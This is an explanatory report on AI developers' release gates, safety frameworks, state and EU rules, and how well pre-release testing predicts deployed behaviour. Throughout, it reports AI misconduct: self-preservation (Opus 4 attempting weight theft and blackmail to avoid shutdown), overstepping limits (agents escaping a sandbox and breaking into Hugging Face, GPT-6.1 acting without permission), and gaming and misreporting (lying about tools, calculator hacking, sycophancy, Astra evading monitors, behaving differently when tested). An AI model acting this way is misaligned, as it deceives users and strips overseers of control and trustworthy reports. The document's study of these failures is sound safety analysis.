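AI developers' safety rules contain two kinds of gate. One is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will add stronger safeguards. For example, OpenAI has one for models that could help an amateur make a known biological weapon, and it can release such a model only once the safeguards are ready. The other kind is a standard that the model or its safeguards must meet, like the acceptance threshold for a helmet. For example, a developer might refuse to release a model that too often lies about what it has done.

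Release gates often tie the safeguards a model needs to its ability. Like the weight steps for Japanese cars, this gives AI developers a reason to aim for a test result just below the capability threshold, where a release costs less. Making a weaker model is an unattractive way to get that result, because customers pay for ability. It costs less to test the model less thoroughly or to interpret an unclear result as a low one.

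### Three developers' rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. The framework requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

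OpenAI sets score levels in advance for its automated tests, but reaching one only indicates that a model may have crossed a threshold. A staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation. To reduce the risk of underestimating what a model can do, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests and treats the result as a lower bound.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
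|---|---|---|---|
| What does the developer assess? | Dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them | Catastrophic risk, in published Risk Reports | Dangerous abilities, with a lower alert threshold as an early warning |
| Number or judgement? | Judgement, informed by scores | Judgement | Scores can trigger the alert, but judgement settles the rest |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate; a board committee can overrule them | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |
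| Who can change the rules? | The company's leadership, after advice from the staff committee | The board, after consulting the trust that elects most of its members | Google |

All three developers can therefore rewrite their own gates, and none relies mainly on a published pass mark. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds in nine developers' policies, but only xAI and Magic heavily emphasized benchmark scores. A published number is easier to check, but it can be very loose. In August 2025, for example, xAI set its limit for dishonesty at lying in fewer than half of the cases on the MASK benchmark.

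### Safeguards added in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its "AI Safety Level 3" protections, which it had not applied to earlier models. They included defences against universal jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards on almost any subject) and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed the weaker protections only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the company's threshold for biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it also couldn't show that the model was far enough away from it.

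Anthropic would very probably have released Opus 4 without this policy, so the gate changed the model's protections rather than whether it was released. The company described this level of protection in 2023, before it had a model that needed it, which gave its engineers a target and time to prepare. But the people who wrote the policy were already worried about biological weapons and might have built similar defences anyway. The gate probably made the protections earlier and more thorough, but we can't tell by how much.

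In the same release, the gate did not cover some behaviour that Anthropic had reported in its own tests of Opus 4. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) lists examples, including attempts by the model to steal its own weights and to blackmail people it believed were going to shut it down. Anthropic decided that this behaviour was not a major new risk and released the model.

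OpenAI took a similar step that summer. In June 2025 it said its models were approaching the High threshold in biology and described the safeguards it was preparing. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can use a computer for the user, as its first High model in that area. As with Opus 4, this was a precaution, taken without definite evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. In August OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High too.

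Both companies treated an uncertain result as a reason to add more safeguards, whereas a developer that only wanted to avoid the expense would have treated it as a reason not to. Both also had reputations to protect, and a biological attack that used one of their models would have been disastrous for them even without a written rule. The safeguards plausibly improved the quality of what was delivered, but neither company has published a measure of how much misuse they prevented.

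A threshold had a milder effect at Google, leading the company to prepare but not to withhold anything. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. It said it had sped up its work on safeguards because a later version might reach it.

A capability threshold matters most the first time a developer crosses it. OpenAI notes in its framework that it can reuse many safeguards, so most later releases may need few new ones. According to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, by December 2025 the company was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk. If nearly every new model is above the threshold, the threshold no longer separates one release from another, and the important question is how good the safeguards have to be. OpenAI requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and deciding whether they do is a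 matter of judgement.

### A break-in during a test

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, during a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were in a research environment, so a release gate could not have stopped them.

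OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the safeguards on the company's released products would probably have prevented the break-in, based on tests OpenAI ran afterwards. If so, the release gate had produced useful protections, but OpenAI was not using them where the accident happened.

OpenAI had anticipated part of this risk, warning in its 2025 framework that a model able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. The framework required safeguards against misbehaving models before "large-scale internal deployment" of any model rated High in cybersecurity. Whether a hacking test counts as deployment is debatable. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's monitoring had focused on internal coding agents and its main training runs, and did not cover every run in which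 a model used tools.

OpenAI then extended the monitoring and replayed the July records through it. The new system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI built the system knowing what had happened, so the replay is not strong evidence that it would catch a different kind of escape.

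### The first model rated Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the July break-in. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had built a working attack that broke out of a well-protected web browser and ran commands on the computer running the browser. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

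The threshold and the break-in both gave OpenAI reason for caution in the same weeks, so it is hard to separate their effects. After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns a reward for doing them well. On 7 August, when OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical, it extended monitoring from training and tests to every use of Astra with tools. The timing makes it fairly clear that this change came from the threshold. The largest training run stayed on hold until 28 August, and OpenAI gave both the break-in and its conclusion about Astra as reasons for slowing down.

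OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company also restricted Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers at first, and acknowledged that this would block some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own security weaknesses. A company that only wanted to look careful would probably have chosen less burdensome measures.

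Without the threshold, OpenAI would probably still have released Astra at about the same time, but with less monitoring and wider access to its hacking abilities. The released model seemed harder to misuse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. Better training methods might have produced some of that improvement even without the threshold.

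OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was worse than Sol on one safety property. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI measured this decline before release but did not make it a gate, and released Astra partly because it broke safety restrictions less often in other tests.

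### The model that OpenAI held back

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a release gate stopping a model from reaching customers. OpenAI planned to release it in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

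According to the Wall Street Journal, as summarised in Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, GPT-6.1 was better than GPT-6 Astra at finishing demanding tasks without help, and less "lazy". But it went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up at the first obstacle. GPT-6.1 seems to have become more persistent but less likely to stay within its limits, and a test of task completion alone would have favoured it.

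OpenAI might have held the model back even without a formal standard, for ordinary business reasons. An agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did is a bad product, and OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny after July. OpenAI also lost relatively little by waiting, because GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old and customers could keep using it. On the other hand, the announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developers' conference, where it has often presented new models. The safety tests probably changed the decision, since the model was an improvement on the measures that usually sell a release.

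The effect of release gates on later models is less clear. Holding back GPT-6.1 was a screening effect, and OpenAI said it would concentrate on making future, more capable models safer. An incentive effect would show up as later models that stay within their authorisation more reliably in use as well as in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI has not published its threshold, so outsiders can't tell how narrowly GPT-6.1 missed it, or whether the threshold is a fixed score or just no decline from the previous model.

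### The September pause and the move to safety cases

OpenAI made that decision during another pause. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

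OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October. It paused in response to an accident, and no model had failed a release test. OpenAI has not said whether the pause delayed any product. The lasting change was to training, which resumed without live internet access for frontier models.

During the pause, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear power industries already rely on them. A safety case for a training run might argue that the model can't reach the internet, that monitors would notice if it did, and that staff could then stop it in time. The September incident would have contradicted the claims that the model can't reach the internet and that staff could stop it in time.

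OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model. They included checking whether models recognise that they are being tested, and setting thresholds for this recognition that would block further training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

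Six weeks later, OpenAI was requiring an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). A central system called Control Room checks whether each job still has permission to run, and can cut off the model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This directly addresses what went wrong in September. But OpenAI went from calling safety cases an aspiration to requiring one for each of these jobs so quickly that it is hard to judge how demanding the cases are.

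By 18 November, OpenAI had set out three stages for a model in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company trains and tests the model in isolation, then lets employees use it for practical work, then releases it. The model has to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. At the research stage, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet know how the model will behave. As the model gains access to more systems, the company relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls built into the product.

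A model can do harm before any customer has it, so the review before internal use fills the most obvious gap in a system of release gates. OpenAI says the new requirements slow its releases. It also wrote that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so outsiders can't tell from the post how often anyone beyond the teams involved will check them. Four outside evaluators have since agreed to examine parts of the process.

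### When the developers changed the rules

A developer that writes its own release gate can change the gate when it becomes inconvenient, much as the Pentagon could accept weapons that missed their reliability thresholds. Some changes improve a bad rule, though, so judging a change requires knowing why and when the developer made it.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, was closer to a pass mark, allowing release only if a model's risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI abolished the low and medium levels. It also stopped rerunning its capability tests with safeguards switched on, calling the method flawed. The criticism is reasonable, because a model that refuses every test question gets a low risk score even if a determined attacker could get round the refusals. But OpenAI replaced the score with a judgement about whether the safeguards are sufficient,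 which is harder for outsiders to check.

The same revision let OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, show that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The reasoning is that one company's restraint achieves less if the same capability is available elsewhere. But the rule also means the least careful developer can influence everyone else's standard.

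The new framework appeared shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who worked on preparedness at the company, said automation had helped it strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder. Faster tests aren't necessarily worse, but they leave experts less time to follow up odd results.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the model would have to meet. The standard no longer required protection against theft of the weights by employees who already had access to systems that process them. Protecting against such insiders is very difficult, and the old wording may have required more than Anthropic intended. Even so, changing the standard so close to the launch looks as if Anthropic was fitting it to the model.

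Anthropic has also had small procedural lapses, including one set of tests that it finished three days late. These lapses had little effect on safety, and we know about them because the company disclosed them when it revised its policy in 2024.

The larger change came on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In its first policy, Anthropic had committed to pause training or delay releases whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3.0 separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic said the thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. It also argued that regulation had moved slowly and that a single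 company could hardly meet the requirements for the most dangerous models, according to MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

These are serious reasons, since the most capable models might come from less careful developers if Anthropic stopped while others continued. But a commitment to stop matters most when a developer has strong reasons not to, and the new policy is weaker in that situation. In exchange, Anthropic publishes more about its risks and has rules for outside review. By July the policy had reached version 3.4, so anyone checking Anthropic's conduct has to know which version applied at the time.

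In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards against misbehaving models that its framework called for. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if the model could also act on its own for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. The framework's 2025 text partly supports both sides, because it mentions long-range autonomy when describing the risk but not in the list of required safeguards.

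A similar problem arose with Astra. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. After 7 August it stopped some Astra work but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. On 1 September it announced both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough. In late September it was still working on a framework to formalize its new practices.

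OpenAI can argue that it kept to the wording, because the halt applied to models that had reached the threshold, and it had described the safeguards by the time it confirmed that Astra had. But this means that OpenAI set the Critical standard while preparing Astra for release. A buyer who sets the limit on defects after seeing the batch can always choose one that the batch will pass. Astra's safeguards may well have been adequate, but they did not have to meet a standard set before the model existed.

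### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

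New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Neither state requires a model to reach a particular score. SB 53 does make it riskier for a developer to ignore its own published framework, because doing so can now violate the law. But a developer can still revise the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change. The law may even encourage vague frameworks, since a developer that commits to less is less likely to violate it.

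The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a gate. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, using measurable levels of model ability, and must not go ahead with a model whose risks it judges unacceptable. The developer still chooses how much risk to accept, but under the Act the European Commission can require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

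There is some evidence that these laws have changed what developers assess. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, saying that it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. In May 2026, it published a separate document on how it meets the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). That document covers harmful manipulation, one of the risks listed in the EU code. This doesn't show that OpenAI has held back or altered a model because of manipulation.

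Newman and colleagues want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds, with a margin of safety, because the public bears the risk. They compare AI with food and medicines, where manufacturers don't have the final say on safety. But Anthropic found it hard to tell when its models had crossed a threshold, even with full access to them. An outside body would have the same problem with less information, but it would have an important advantage because it would not lose sales by blocking a release.

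### Are developers staying below the compute line?

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these were among the most capable models of their time. This might look like designing to a threshold, as when a carmaker makes a car just heavy enough to qualify for an easier target.

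Kaplan's statement alone doesn't show that. Anthropic could have ended up below the threshold because it needed less computation. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. Suppose such improvements cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. Matching a model that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would then take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026. A developer could use eight times that much to build a better model and still be under the threshold.

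Anthropic would also gain little from deliberately keeping models below the threshold. If it has trained even one model above it, as the word "most" suggests, it has to publish a framework regardless of the size of its other models. Keeping a particular model below the threshold would spare the company some reporting on that model, but it already publishes long safety reports voluntarily.

Better evidence of avoidance would be a cluster of models just under 10^26, especially if it appeared after the states adopted that threshold and only among developers the laws cover. Models at a tenth of the threshold would suggest efficiency instead. Researchers can't easily check this, because developers rarely publish their compute figures and, according to Kaplan, public estimates have typically been too high. Researchers would also need to know how each company counts, since California includes later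 stages such as reinforcement learning, and a developer that counted only the first stage of training would get a lower total.

The states' computation threshold now misses some of the models they most wanted to cover. The AI Act's lower threshold of 10^25 operations, above which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, catches more of them, but it too will miss more as algorithms improve. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory rules based on what models can do instead of how much computation went into them. Such rules would match the danger more closely, but they would make a developer's legal duties depend on test results that the developer can influence.

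## How well do an AI model's test results predict its behaviour after release?

Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results made sense only if those results helped predict how it would behave in use. OpenAI's tests had been a poor guide to behaviour seventeen months earlier, in April 2025, when the company updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, praised bad ideas and encouraged anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

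OpenAI explained the mistake in a post that May. The update had scored well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who judge a model by talking to it, thought its behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, so the testers had only their impressions to support their concern. OpenAI released the update based on the good results, and later called this the wrong decision.

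The users' approval was weak evidence because people may enjoy a flattering reply even if daily flattery leaves them worse off. A trial that measures approval therefore tends to favour a sycophantic model. The expert testers were more accurate, but a company that held back a model whenever a tester felt uneasy might release very little.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users volunteer to try new models early. It also said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even without a clear measurement. The decision on GPT-6.1 is consistent with that promise.

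### Why tests and use give different failure rates

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, but even a test of the right behaviour can give a misleading failure rate. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, rather than its abilities. Testers give the model a set of inputs and judge whether it does the right thing on each. The failure rate is the share of inputs on which it doesn't, so the rate depends on which inputs the testers chose.

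Suppose a model fails on 10% of difficult prompts and 0.01% of ordinary ones, and one in 10,000 prompts from real users is difficult. A test made up of difficult prompts gives a failure rate of 10%, but users see about 11 failures per 100,000 prompts, ten of them on ordinary prompts. If the developer halves the failure rate on difficult prompts, the test result falls from 10% to 5%, while the rate among users falls only from about 11 to 10.5 per 100,000.

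Developers test models on difficult prompts because random ones would produce few failures to study. But when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, OpenAI cautioned that deliberately difficult tests don't directly represent real-world misbehaviour. Such tests can also make a model look safer than it is. GPT-5.4 had an unsafe rate of 0.0% on OpenAI's difficult prompts about non-violent crime, but *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports 11.4 unsafe replies per 100,000 in ordinary use.

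Many tests also stop after one question and one reply. Cisco, which sells security products, attacked a group of models with single messages and with longer conversations. The success rate across models ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% with single messages and from 7.89% to 88.30% with longer conversations. The two methods ranked the models differently, so a buyer who relied on the single-message test could have picked a model that was more vulnerable in longer conversations than the alternatives.

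Anthropic recommends judging whole conversations and failing the model if any reply is inappropriate. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a partner for a widowed relative. Each question may look harmless by itself. Scoring by conversation also raises the failure rate. A model that fails on 1% of replies, independently each time, fails in 9.6% of ten-reply conversations, so readers need to know whether a developer is reporting failures per reply or per conversation.

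A model's score also depends on what the test counts. A model that refuses every question about suicide gets a perfect score if the test counts refusals, but it leaves a person in crisis without help. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports that Anthropic wants developers to measure both harmful compliance and needless refusal. Developers often use another AI model to judge replies, and it may pass a reply that contains harmful information because the reply also includes a warning.

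Some differences between testing and release make a model look worse in tests than it would be in a product. For example, the Claude models that attacked outside systems during hacking tests in 2026 ran without the misuse filters and monitoring that Anthropic normally adds for customers. A developer may want to know how a model behaves without these safeguards, but the results don't predict what customers will see.

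### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's method for making such a forecast is called Deployment Simulation. Williams and colleagues describe it in five steps:

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches those replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
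4. AI graders label each reply for the known kinds. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast for that fault.
5. After the release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The study covered about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, between August 2025 and March 2026. The graders looked for 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the other nine involved dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool.

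Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts, which the company takes from conversations where earlier models misbehaved. These prompts covered only nine of the behaviours. The other used the last model's rate of misbehaviour as the prediction for the new one.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the difficult prompts. The two methods disagreed in only five cases, all about extremism or violent crime. In the three extremism cases, the difficult prompts produced a rate of 0.0% for both the old and new models, so they predicted neither a rise nor a fall, which the researchers counted as wrong.

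A developer also can't know before a release which rates will change by that much. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times. The simulation still did better, but by much less than it did on the large changes alone.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

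| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, the rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. The last row shows the worst error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts, which was for calculator hacking, where a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled, to 21 times the predicted level. If OpenAI had set a release limit of 5 in 100,000 for this behaviour, GPT-5.4 would have passed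 easily on the forecast, but its rate after release would have been seven times the limit.

Assuming that rates would stay the same from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 would have worked about as well overall as the simulation. The rates in the paper give a median error of about a factor of 1.5 for both methods. The simulation was off by more than a factor of two for five behaviours, and the no-change assumption for seven. In the paper's formal comparison, the simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but not on average. It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9.

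The simulation can still be useful because it can warn that a new model may be worse, which the no-change assumption can never do. A release gate needs to detect changes like the tripling of lies about tools. But when the simulation predicts a large change, a developer can't yet be sure whether it comes from the model or from a fault in the simulation.

Most of the largest errors seem to have come from such faults. Williams and colleagues checked this by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have matched the rates in real use, but for some behaviours the rates were far off. Without this problem, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was software that differed from what customers used, and say they have since fixed it. Forecasts for later models would show whether the fix was enough.

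The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before any of them had looked at the results. They therefore could not have fitted the new forecasts to the results, but OpenAI did not have these forecasts when it decided to release the model. With the original forecasts, the simulation was not significantly better than either simpler method.

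Williams and colleagues corrected two errors after seeing the results, and both corrections made their own method look worse. The final comparison with difficult prompts favours the simulation (*p* = 0.047), but because of the late correction they don't treat it as a confirmed result.

### What the simulation leaves out

The sample included only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It left out business accounts, coding agents, conversations with attached files and companies that build on OpenAI's models. Rates could be quite different in those cases.

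The same AI graders produced both the forecast and the later measurement. If they overlook a subtle kind of deception, they will overlook it both times, and the forecast will look accurate. To detect several kinds of dishonesty, the graders rely on the model's reasoning, which works only as long as the reasoning reveals what the model is doing.

A model also doesn't have one fixed failure rate to predict. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under the same model than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the model's standing instructions during those weeks. Users also find new uses for a more capable model, and old conversations can't include those uses.

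Williams and colleagues established in retrospect that the audit for unfamiliar faults would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before release. This is the audit's one success, and they call it limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour.

Agents are harder to simulate. A coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls, on files and websites that have changed since the original conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI therefore uses a second AI model to simulate the tools' responses, based on a saved copy of the code and records of earlier responses. It tried this on about 120,000 sessions by its own staff. When a judge model compared real and simulated sessions in pairs, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time at first.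 With all the extra material, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The paper gives forecasts for GPT-5.5 from this method, but no later results to check them against.

Outside evaluators can't get OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. With WildChat, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using the private conversations. They were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a rough check, but an outsider could run it on any company's model without asking for the company's logs.

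### No failures in a million tests

Test results are worst at predicting rare harms. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, behaviour just below that rate would occur almost 5,000 times a day.

A test without any failures does put a limit on how common a failure can be. If a model fails with probability *p* each time, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

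$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a model with a billion uses a day, it gives:

| Trials with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
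| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower than the bound, or zero. But a developer would need three billion trials without a failure, equal to three days of use, to show by this kind of testing alone that a failure happens no more than once a day.

The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the graders notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. The trials must also be independent. A million replies to the same 1,000 prompts provide little evidence about other prompts, and in the worst case count as only 1,000 trials.

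Difficult prompts are more useful than random ones for estimating how often rare failures occur. If testers knew that their prompts made a certain failure 1,000 times as likely as in ordinary use, a million trials without that failure would put an upper limit of 3 in a billion on the ordinary rate, or three failures a day at a billion uses a day. But the figure of 1,000 is hard to know. Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could oversample risky conversations and correct for it afterwards, but even this won't find a harm that depends on an ability no earlier model had.

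### Models that recognise a test

AI models can also detect when they are being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to label each transcript as a test or as real use. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend), and for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone is grading or overseeing it.

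| Measure | Real use | Simulated use | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts labelled as tests | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | Within 2.6 times of real use | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | Within 2.6 times of real use | 0.84–76% |

Simulated conversations avoid most of the signs of a test because real people wrote them. Traditional tests were often easy to spot from their format, such as exam-style questions. But the first row shows only that the model can tell the difference when asked, and it may not consider the question while doing a task.

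*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) separates three questions: whether a model's internal activity differs between tests and ordinary use, whether the model mentions the difference, and whether the difference affects its behaviour. In all six openly available models it studied, internal activity differed in at least some layers. A developer who only reads a model's reasoning could therefore underestimate how often it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this possibility among its limitations.

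Metagaming may be increasing. OpenAI found that it rose during parts of the training meant to improve the abilities of o3 and later models. The increase also appeared in games and tests of ability, so it wasn't just a response to alignment tests.

### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has reported that its models recognised a test in some scenarios and behaved differently. This correlation is hard to interpret because a crude, artificial scenario may make a model more likely to mention a test and also make the right answer more obvious. The model would then behave better when it mentions the test, even if recognising it had no effect.

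Williams and colleagues used AI monitors to read the model's reasoning and judge whether awareness of a test had influenced its decisions. They found more influence in traditional alignment tests than in simulated use. This evidence is more direct than a correlation, but it still depends on the reasoning accurately reflecting why the model acted.

Schoen and colleagues tested whether a model's belief that it is being tested affects its behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), they kept the task the same and changed that belief by intervening on the models' reasoning. Models covertly broke rules less often when they believed the task was a test of alignment than when they didn't. A developer that ignored this effect would overestimate how well a model will behave after release.

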